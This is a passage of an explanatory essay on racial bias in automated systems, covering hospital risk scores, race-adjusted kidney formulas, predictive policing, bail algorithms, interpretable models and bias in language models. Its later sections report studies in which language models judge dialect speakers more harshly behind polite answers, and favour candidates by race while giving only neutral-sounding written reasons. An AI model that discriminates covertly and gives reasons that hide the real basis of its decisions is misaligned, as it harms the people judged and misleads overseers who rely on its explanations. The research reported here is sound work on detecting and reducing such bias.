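A model trained to predict avoidable costs identified more of the spending that a programme might prevent than the total-cost model did, and it raised the Black share of selected patients by half. A model trained to predict illness raised that share further and identified almost as much avoidable spending as the total-cost model. Saving money is therefore a weak argument for predicting total costs.

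None of these labels measures how much a patient would gain from the programme, which is what a hospital would most like to know. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients gain the most, but the study did not test whether they do.

Doctors had a chance to correct the ranking but changed it very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled. If the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%. The paper's test found that this difference could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

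### Changing the label

After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients nationwide. The manufacturer found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced future cost with a label that combined health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

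This test used existing records. The researchers were working unpaid with the company to put an improved label into a later version, but it is unconfirmed whether hospitals ever received such a version.

Developers may be able to spot a bad label before they build a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tried a method called AEquity on the same example. The method compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels, and could identify the least biased one from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. It can only find a better label than cost if someone has recorded one.

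### Formulas that include race

Some medical formulas include race deliberately. The best-known one estimates how well the kidneys filter blood, usually from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. For almost four decades, according to HCPLive (2026), clinicians calculated this differently for Black patients than for everyone else. The usual justification was that Black people tended to have more creatinine at the same level of kidney function, so an unadjusted formula would underestimate their kidney function.

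The adjustment could delay a transplant. US patients can generally start building up time on the kidney waiting list once their estimate falls to 20. Suppose a Black patient and a white patient both have an unadjusted estimate of 18, and the formula adds 15% for Black patients. The white patient qualifies immediately, but the Black patient's estimate becomes 20.7, so that patient has to get sicker first. Consumer Reports' *Medical algorithms have a race problem* points out that patients might never learn that their race had delayed an operation.

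The kidney formula and the hospital score could both make Black patients look healthier than they were, but they need different fixes. Removing race from the kidney formula eliminates its racial adjustment. The hospital score did not use race, and adding it would have changed little because the model would still have been predicting cost rather than illness.

Other formulas also adjust for race. Lung-function tests use a lower expected lung capacity for Black people, which The Markup's *Is the patient black check this box for yes* (2025) says makes it harder for them to get on the lung transplant list. A calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean predicted a lower chance of success for Black and Hispanic women, which led doctors to perform more caesareans on them, according to *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026), a brief from the US health policy research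 organisation KFF. Adjusting for race can also make Black patients look sicker. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* lists a heart-disease calculator that gave them a higher risk than other patients with the same results, which may have led doctors to prescribe them statins disproportionately.

### What happened after race came out

A task force that included two African American patients spent ten months on the kidney formula and unanimously recommended a version without race in 2021, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *Removing Race from Diagnosing Kidney Disease and Addressing Health Inequities*. It also recommended wider use of a second blood marker, cystatin C. The US transplant network barred race-based estimates in 2022. In 2023 it told every transplant centre to review its waiting list and credit Black patients with the time they had lost under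 the old formulas.

More Black patients then received kidneys, according to a JAMA Internal Medicine study described in the American Kidney Fund's *Removing race from kidney tests increases Black patient transplants*. The Fund credits the race-neutral calculation, but the restored waiting time also moved people up the list, so the increase does not measure the effect of the new formula alone.

*From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reported in October that health systems have adopted the new formula unevenly. Doctors also use kidney estimates when deciding on drugs, and in June the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide change in that practice. A lower estimate can help someone who needs a transplant, but it may also lead a doctor to reduce or withhold a drug, so an error in either direction can do harm.

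KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), published in November, found that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions had moved away from race-based tools. In 2025, the trade magazine For The Record cited a study that identified 48 clinical calculators with race adjustments, only seven of which had dropped them. The California Health Care Foundation says progress has been slow because clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers each control only part of the process.

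Critics argue that removing race from a tool could make it less precise and worsen care. The Digital Medicine Society's *De-implementing racial bias in healthcare step 4* replies that doctors should use the most relevant evidence about each patient instead of broad racial categories. That works if such evidence exists, as with cystatin C. Otherwise, a developer may have to choose between a crude adjustment for race and a less accurate estimate.

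Removing race data can also change how clinics compare. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, rates dialysis centres partly by comparing how many of their patients die with the number expected for similar patients. In July 2025 officials stopped collecting some of the race and ethnicity data used in those calculations. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) reports that thousands of centres could appear better or worse as a result, even if their care stayed the same. Patients may use these ratings to choose a centre.

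### Whether deployed tools have improved

The 2019 study led to a tested fix, but there is little evidence that health tools in general have become fairer. A review of 30 studies from 2013 to 2023, cited in KFF's April 2026 brief, found that AI use in health care was associated with wider racial disparities. The review covered studies that had looked for racial bias, so it cannot show how common the problem is among all tools in use, and it does not cover tools introduced since then.

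One scheduling system that used employment, ZIP code, insurance type and missed appointments made Black patients wait 33% longer. A suicide-prediction model detected 62% of suicides among white patients but only 10% among Black patients.

When race is removed from a formula, some writing about that formula still includes it. In one study that KFF cites, every chatbot tested wrongly stated that Black people normally have lower lung function. Chatbots change quickly, so current ones may do better.

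Hospitals now face less federal pressure to look for such gaps. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule in which the US health department dropped disparate impact as a test of discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law for federally funded programmes. A test of intent would probably have missed the gap in the cost-based score, since the manufacturer apparently did not know about it. A 2024 Colorado law requires health providers and insurers to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but legal challenges have delayed it.

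## Competing explanations of the disparities

A disparity can arise without anyone intending it, as apparently happened with the hospital score. Researchers disagree about what causes these disparities. Some blame the people who build the systems, and others blame the records, the algorithms or the society that produced all of them. Still others argue that many of the gaps reflect real differences in outcomes, and that human decision-makers do worse than the systems.

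### The people who build the systems

The Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford argued in a 2016 New York Times essay that artificial intelligence reflects the values of its creators, so it matters who designs it and who sits on company boards. The essay linked the photo label, the risk score and Amazon's delivery maps. In a passage reprinted by Boing Boing, she wrote that the people warning most loudly about superintelligence were affluent white men, while people who already faced bias were living with the threats now.

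Crawford also gave a different explanation in the essay, that a system trained mostly on photos of white people will have trouble recognising anyone else. She mentioned Nikon camera software that misread Asian people as blinking and a Hewlett-Packard webcam that had difficulty with dark skin. Either explanation could fit such cases, since a mostly white team might not notice that most of its photos show white people.

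In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues separated the two explanations with an experiment on about 400 machine-learning engineers, most from a university bootcamp and the rest freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's maths test scores from the biographical details in a job application. The researchers gave one randomly chosen group of engineers representative training data and the other three groups data that under-represented some kinds of people. One of those three groups also got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and another got the reminder plus a short technical guide to correcting the data. The researchers then ran the programs on 20,000 new people whose real scores they knew.

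In one study, biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data was indirect, because engineers who had it worked longer and responded more to incentives. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. VentureBeat nevertheless reported the study under a headline calling white men the worst at reducing AI bias.

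The study did find one advantage in mixed-gender teams. Two men tended to make similar errors, so averaging their predictions removed less error than averaging a man's and a woman's. For example, if someone's true score is 250 and two men both predict 240, their average is ten points too low. If a woman predicts 260, the average of her prediction and one man's is 250.

Advice helped less than better data did. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less erratic. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not understand it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder.

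This experiment is good evidence against the idea that prejudice enters mostly while people write code, but it is weaker evidence about race. The researchers tested for discrimination by changing an applicant's gender, and only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino. The researchers also chose the data and the outcome to predict. In a company, employees make those choices, which is where the hospital score went wrong. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote Gender Shades, argued in *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) that people who design an aptitude test inevitably build in their own ideas of who would be good at the job. A more varied team might design a different test, but the experiment did not examine this because the engineers could not choose the data or the outcome.

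### Police records and feedback loops

PredPol is a program that police use to decide where to patrol. Its algorithm comes from earthquake research and treats crimes a little like aftershocks. Each small square of a city has a baseline crime rate, and every recorded crime raises the predicted rate there for a while. The program uses only the type, place and time of past crimes.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac tested the published algorithm on drug crimes in Oakland. Police records miss most drug use, so the researchers estimated where it occurred from a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of mostly poor, non-white neighbourhoods as elsewhere. The algorithm would have kept sending police back to the places with many arrests, and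 so would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

A second simulation in *To predict and serve?* had officers find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them and added those extra crimes to the next day's data. The algorithm then predicted a growing share of the city's crime in the squares it had already flagged.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the mathematics of such a loop. Suppose one officer covers two districts with equal crime, and has a 10% chance of finding a crime on any visit to either. The old records list 60 crimes in district A and 40 in B. Each day the officer picks a district at random, with odds in proportion to the recorded crimes, and adds any new discovery to the records. On average, this happens over 1,000 days:

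| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded crimes at the start | 60 | 40 |
| Days on patrol | 600 | 400 |
| New crimes found | 60 | 40 |
| Recorded crimes at the end | 120 | 80 |

District A still has 60% of the recorded crime, but the new records don't confirm the old ones because they only reflect where the officer went.

Chance can change the split, especially early on. A's long-run share of patrols follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts, 60 and 40. This gives A about a 98% chance of keeping the larger share in the long run. With starting counts of six and four, the chance would be about 75%.

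If the crime rates differ at all, one district eventually gets every patrol. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the rates are 10% and 11%, and the officer ends up always visiting the second district. This result is less alarming than it sounds because the shift can be very slow. If A has the 10% rate and B the 11% rate, and the records again start at 60 and 40, it would take roughly 180 years of daily patrols for B's record just to match A's.

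The loop works much faster if the rates differ more and old records drop out. In a 1,000-day simulation with Oakland figures, Ensign and colleagues compared the two areas with the most recorded drug crime. Based on estimated drug use, the busier area should have received 57% of patrols, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there. Including crimes reported by residents weakened the loop but did not remove it.

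Police could correct for the loop by discarding the records of some crimes that officers discover, and discarding a larger share in places they visit often. In the first example, they would keep 40% of the 60 new crimes in A and 60% of the 40 in B, which leaves 24 in each.

### What happened in the field

PredPol's Brian MacDonald told Mic that the company did not predict drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that residents' reports can be skewed too, because some communities report more crime than others. That is true, but it does not show that burglary reports are as skewed as drug-crime records.

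*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from a real trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Brantingham and Mohler were also founders of PredPol. Officers received a daily map of 20 small boxes to patrol for burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day's map came at random from either the algorithm or a human analyst, and the officers did not know which.

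| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the analysts' maps and the algorithm's. Black people made up 49% of those arrested in the analysts' boxes and 56% in the algorithm's. The algorithm's boxes had nearly twice as many arrests, but also nearly twice as much reported crime, because the algorithm chose places with more crime. Total arrests in each division hardly changed.

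The trial is evidence that PredPol did not make arrests more racially skewed than human analysts did. It does not refute the Oakland simulation, which concerned drug crime. It was also a poor test for feedback loops, because the two kinds of map alternated within the same divisions, so any loop would have affected the records used to make both.

The Markup (2021) examined 5.9 million predictions that PredPol made for 38 US cities and counties. The predictions fell most heavily on areas with many Black, Latino and poor residents. In 20 of the 38 places, most white residents lived in areas with fewer predictions than the median, or none. The same was true of Black residents in only four. But in the 11 places that supplied arrest data, arrests in the predicted areas were no more common on days with a prediction than on other days. This is evidence against a strong feedback loop, which requires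 police to find more crime where the software sends them, but hardly any department could show whether its officers had followed the predictions.

Extra patrols can also protect people. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) compared predicted hot spots in Pittsburgh that got extra patrols with others that did not. Serious violent crime was 25.3% lower in the patrolled hot spots, and the number of non-white victims was 39.7% lower. The researchers found no sign of excessive arrests. The numbers were small, with 24 fewer crimes in a year, and only foot patrols had a clear effect. The police had instructions to engage with residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement, and the researchers warned that aggressive policing could do substantial harm. But a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime,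 according to the R Street Institute.

PredPol defended its algorithm by citing the benefit to victims. One of its founders had led a study that found the software would have exposed Latino residents of Indianapolis to two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. The researchers had a version that reduced the gap but was somewhat less accurate. PredPol's chief executive told The Markup that the company did not adopt this version because it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

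### Data or algorithm

A public argument about whether data or algorithms cause bias began in June 2020, after PULSE, a Duke University program that sharpens pixelated faces, turned a photo of Barack Obama into an image of a white man. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the mostly white training photos and wrote that the same system trained in Senegal would make everyone look African (Synced, 2020). Gebru, by then co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, replied that she was "sick of this framing" and added, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias" (The Gradient).

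The technical question was whether the same data could have produced a different face. Many sharp faces look identical once pixelated. PULSE searches the faces that another model, StyleGAN, can generate until it finds one that matches the pixelated picture. The artist Mario Klingemann used the same StyleGAN model but started the search from different random points, and got more non-white faces from the Obama picture, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

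A program's method can make its results more imbalanced than its training data. Suppose 80% of the training faces that fit a pixelated picture are white. A program that picks one of them at random returns a white face 80% of the time, while one that always picks the most common type returns a white face every time. Better data would help both programs.

LeCun later listed other causes, including the model's objective and how people use the model. He still considered data the main cause in modern systems, because neural networks learn features that programmers used to design by hand. The computer scientist Charles Isbell objected that this view moves responsibility away from designers, who ought to examine their own assumptions.

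LeCun blamed unbalanced data for PULSE's errors, as did the program's creators. That explanation was mostly reasonable but incomplete. When the creators trained PULSE on a more diverse set, its accuracy with respect to race still ranged from 79% to 90%, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*. LeCun's explanation works less well as a general rule. The hospital score had accurate billing data on every patient, but its developers chose the wrong thing to predict.

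### Racial hierarchy

Gebru also told LeCun to learn from scholars such as Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton. In *Race After Technology* (2019), Benjamin argues that new tools often reproduce racial hierarchy while appearing more objective than the people they replace. She calls this the "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation in the American South. If designers treat an unequal society as a neutral starting point, their tools can harm Black people even if no programmer is prejudiced and race is not an input.

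The Amazon map and the hospital score fit this description well. So does PredPol's marketing, in which the company said that leaving out race "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations". But cases that became famous because they harmed Black people cannot show how often neutral-seeming tools do so. A fair test would take a random sample of automated systems and count which groups their errors hurt. Finding that the errors hurt white people about as often would be evidence against Benjamin's view. Some results do show white people faring worse, such as CLIP's tendency to give white faces the most crime-related labels.

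The claim about apparent objectivity is easier to test. Researchers could show people the same unfair decision, tell half that it came from software and half that it came from an official, and see which half objects more. Albright's suggestion that Kentucky judges used recommendations to avoid blame is consistent with Benjamin's view, but it concerns blame for releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime, not for racial bias.

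Microsoft removed most of its errors on the portraits of darker-skinned women in little more than a year, without any change in American society. Benjamin could answer that the company acted only after outsiders exposed the problem. That may be right, but if both a lasting gap and a quick repair count as support for the theory, neither tests it well.

### Real differences and worse judges

Some disparities can arise without any flaw in the software. Different rates of recorded rearrest explain much of the COMPAS dispute, though not why those rates differ. Real differences between groups cannot explain why photos of Black people were labelled "gorillas", because the correct answer was never in doubt. Even where a real difference exists, the system may still be flawed. The hospital score reflected a real difference in cost, but cost was a bad measure of who needed help.

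Defenders of algorithms also point out that the alternative is usually a person's judgment. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors, compared an algorithm with judges, using data on about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The algorithm predicted who would fail to appear in court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. It used the charge and the defendant's record and age, but not race.

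The researchers could not observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, but similar cases went to judges who differed in strictness. So the researchers took the defendants released by lenient judges, used the algorithm to choose which of them to jail, and compared the results with those of stricter judges.

If the algorithm had jailed as many people as the judges did, failures to appear would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, it could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. The judges had released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released then missed court.

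In the researchers' simulation, ranking defendants by risk alone slightly raised the Black share of people in jail, from 57.3% to 59.8%. Requiring equal release rates for every race lowered that share to 48.8% and still reduced failures to appear by 23.0%, only slightly less than ranking by risk alone did.

These figures show what would happen if judges always followed the algorithm, but they don't. Judges may also have good reasons to release someone, such as a job or a child, that a prediction of missed court dates leaves out. But Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges in New York make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, Courthouse News reported.

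An algorithm can outperform judges and still be unfair. Estimates from New York City show that a sophisticated bail algorithm discriminated against Black defendants even though its training data did not include race.

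## Interpretability as a remedy

Nobody could have found the New York bail algorithm's discrimination by reading its list of inputs. Supporters of interpretability hope that seeing how a model reaches its decisions would help people find and remove such bias. A developer can replace the model with one simple enough to read, add an explanation to each decision, or examine and edit the model's internal calculations.

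### Rules short enough to read

The Duke computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who helped reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula, has made a well-known case for simple models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls a model a "black box" if it is secret or too complicated for people to understand. She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate readable models are at the same task.

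Rudin argues that complex models are often no more accurate than simpler ones for data that come in meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests, though many developers assume they are. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped more, because it let the team find mistakes in the data. Her argument is weaker for photographs, where she accepts that neural networks have brought major gains.

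Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested the idea on ProPublica's Broward County data. Rudin was one of the team. Their program, CORELS, searches for the list of if-then rules that makes this sum as small as possible:

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If it is 0.005, the program chooses a longer list only if each extra rule lowers the error rate by at least half a percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so the program calculates the lowest sum that any completion of an unfinished list could reach. If that sum is higher than the sum for the best list found so far, the program drops the unfinished list and every list that begins with it. Once it has tried or dropped every list, it has proved that no other list built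 from the same candidate rules has a lower sum on the training data.

One of the lists it found predicts whether police will arrest a defendant again within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
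4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Such lists were right 66.5% of the time on defendants not used in training, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time. The difference is negligible because both figures varied by about two percentage points between test groups. More complex methods did no better, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. An even shorter list, which did not use sex, was also about as accurate as COMPAS. It flagged everyone with more than three prior offences and everyone under 25 with two or three.

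Readable rules are easy to challenge because a defence lawyer could quickly spot their flaws. The first rule above flags every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no record. The list also flags a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences but not a 19-year-old woman with the same record, which is hard to justify.

Short rules also leave less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin calculates that if clerks get 1% of answers wrong on a form with over 130 items, more than half of all forms will contain an error. That figure is too high if each COMPAS score uses only 26 questions, as the company's documentation suggests, but about a quarter of the scores would still rest on at least one wrong answer.

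The rule lists, like COMPAS, still had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues point out that Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had longer records, averaging 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6 for white defendants. They suggest that this could explain the gap in both tools, and acknowledge that their own models may not be fair.

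A readable rule can also produce a disparity that nobody notices. Amazon's stated criteria for same-day delivery were short, but its map still left out Roxbury. A rule list that CORELS produced from New York police stops could have the same problem. It predicts that an officer will find a weapon if the reason for the stop was a suspicious object or if the stop took place on transit property. Readers can see that the list uses location, but they need data on who gets stopped on transit property to tell whether it burdens one race more.

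Rudin sees profit as the biggest obstacle, because a company can hardly charge for each use of four published rules. Readable models can also take more skill and computing time to build. Some companies argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin answers that if a score measures the right thing, people can improve their score only by improving what it measures. This argument fits the Broward rules well, because a defendant could get a better prediction only by growing older or committing fewer offences.

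### Explanations added afterwards

A company can instead keep its complex model and attach an explanation to each decision. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a given output. Both can do this without access to the model's inner workings, by feeding it altered inputs and recording the results.

Suppose a model gives a 22-year-old with four prior offences an 80% risk of rearrest. LIME creates many slightly different versions of this defendant, such as a 23-year-old with four offences and a 22-year-old with three, and gets the model's score for each. It then fits a simple formula to those scores, giving more weight to the versions most similar to the real defendant. In this formula, each extra offence might add six percentage points to the risk and each extra year of age might subtract two. The formula describes how the model scores only people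 similar to this defendant, and could be quite wrong for a 50-year-old.

SHAP borrows a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It asks what the model would predict on average if it knew only some of the inputs, and fills in the unknown ones with values from other people. These numbers are invented:

| Inputs the model knows | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40% |
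| Age only | 50% |
| Prior offences only | 60% |
| Both | 80% |

Age adds 10 points to the prediction if it is included first and 20 if it is included second, so SHAP assigns age the average, 15. Prior offences add 20 points if included first and 30 if second, so they get 25. The two values add up to the 40 points by which this defendant's prediction exceeds the average prediction. With more inputs, SHAP averages over all possible orders or a sample of them.

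Such a breakdown does not show whether an input's weight is justified. The 25 points for prior offences would be the same whether the defendant had committed more crimes than other people or had only been caught more often.

Explanations of this kind can mislead people about whether a model relies on race, and Rudin considers ProPublica's regression on COMPAS scores an example. She also objects more generally that an explanation cannot match a complex model exactly, because it could then replace the model. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases those are. This is a serious problem for a defendant, who has only one case, but less of one for a developer looking for faults, who can treat the explanation as a hint and check it.

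Rudin accepts that explanations can expose some gross errors. One neural network for reading X-rays had learned to rely on the word "portable", which appeared on images from a certain type of machine, and she thinks even an added explanation would have revealed this. But she also shows heat maps of the parts of a dog photo that a network used. The maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same, so they don't explain why the network assigned one label rather than the other.

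### Dialect bias behind polite answers

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, contain too many numbers for anyone to read as a list of rules. Users can ask a model about race directly, but its answers may be a poor guide to how it treats people. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, compared the answers with the treatment in 12 versions of five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

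The researchers used African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. They worked mainly with 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet starts with "I be so happy", translated as "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, they put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with words like "intelligent" or "lazy". They also ran the test on unrelated tweets in each variety, since real applicants would not write matching texts.

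The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. The models associated the dialect with more negative adjectives than participants in any of those studies had chosen for African Americans. When asked openly about African Americans, most of the models described them more positively than the participants ever had.

Developers often train models on human feedback. People rate answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. To see whether this helped, the researchers compared GPT-3, which was not trained this way, with GPT-3.5, which was. The table gives the average rating of the adjectives most strongly associated with each prompt, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

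| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Contains African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The open descriptions improved a lot, but the change in the second row was small enough to be due to chance. Larger models showed less open bias than smaller ones but more bias against the dialect. In Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, the co-author Pratyusha Ria Kalluri said companies had "just gotten better at the things that they've been critiqued for".

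The bias also affected decisions. The models matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases for dialect speakers and 22.8% for standard English speakers. The rates mean little because no court would try anyone on a tweet alone, but the defendants differed only in their language. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or errors could not adequately explain the results.

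Later studies have mostly confirmed that dialect matters, but the pattern varies between models. For *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) did their own training of Llama 3 and Mistral on human preferences, which is a cleaner test than comparing two commercial products that may differ in other ways. The training barely changed the hidden associations. Llama 3 linked the dialect with both very good and very bad traits, and standard English with neutral ones. The models' open associations with African Americans were negative on average.

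In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate the same paired tweets for 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. When the models rated each tweet separately, the bias against the dialect was often small to moderate. It grew when they saw both versions together, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect rose by about half. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants against one another may therefore get more bias than a test of single applications would suggest.

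Naming the dialect in the side-by-side test made the bias worse for two of the three models, whereas Hofmann and colleagues found the opposite when they named the racial group. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found more bias in most cases when the prompt named a German dialect than when it used one. Training against open racism may not cover dialect labels.

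The problem may come partly from developers filtering much of the dialect out of their training text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during training, tend to give the dialect lower scores.

Kondapally and colleagues tried to fix the bias by training Llama 3.1 to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This narrowed the gap for about half the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but widened it for others, including intelligence. The models in these studies are at least a year and a half old, so how strongly the best models of late 2026 share the bias is unconfirmed.

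### Editing race out of a hiring model

If training mainly changes a model's outward behavior, developers might do better to change its internal computations. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried this on a hiring task. Marks works at Anthropic, whose Claude was among the models they tested. The researchers gave each model real IT résumés, changed only the names to suggest a different race or gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate.

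Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a brief legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In a simple test, these instructions almost eliminated the racial gap. Then the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6% to 9% in interview rates, and the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2% to 11%. Whenever a racial gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones, and gender gaps favoured women over men.

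It was hard to predict which prompts would cause a gap. Asking the commercial models to reason step by step removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The researchers suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were responsible, but deleting them made little difference.

An employer who checked the models' written reasons for discrimination would have found nothing wrong. The researchers searched the reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They also looked closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and even for these the model gave only neutral-sounding reasons.

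So the researchers edited the models' internal calculations. At each stage of processing, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers called an activation. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, a pattern of numbers along which the two groups differ. The edit then moves every activation to the midpoint between the groups:

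edited activation = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction scaled to a length of 1, v·u measures how far v lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If u is (0.6, 0.8), b is 3 and v is (3, 4), then v·u is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, which is 2 above the midpoint. The edit subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (1.8, 2.4), whose position along u is 3, the midpoint. All candidates end up at the same point along the race direction but can still differ in every other direction, such as one that represents experience.

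Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender and applied both edits throughout four open models. The remaining gaps were typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Before the edit, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The edit's success here is good evidence that it removed more than a reaction to names, because the researchers had found the race direction using a separate set of artificial texts.

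The edit usually reduced general performance only slightly. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by less than half a percentage point for two of the models, 1.1 points for the larger Gemma 3 and 3.7 points for the smaller one. A cruder edit, which removed the race component entirely instead of moving it to the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The experiment partly challenges the idea that people must understand a decision before they can fix it. Karvonen and Marks only had to find where the models represented race, and they never found out why a company description brought the bias back. But an employer needs access to a model's activations to make such an edit, and customers of GPT-4o or Gemini do not have that access. The tests also covered only Black and white candidates and left out full job descriptions, which real screening would include.

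An earlier experiment at Anthropic shows how an internal edit can go wrong. The company had used dictionary learning to find millions of "features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, each a direction that becomes active when the text concerns a certain topic. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers turned 29 of these features up or down and measured the effect on tests of social bias. Turning up a feature that responded to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. The feature's label described the texts that activated it but poorly predicted its effect on the model's answers. Steering two features related to neutrality and multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine categories tested. But very strong steering in either direction damaged the model's general abilities, and in a small comparison, ordinary instructions worked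 about as precisely as steering.

### Newer evidence from inside the models

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, found the same preference in a much larger test covering 29 models and 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions chose Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white ones, about the same advantage as eight extra months of education. They chose women 13% more often than men, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

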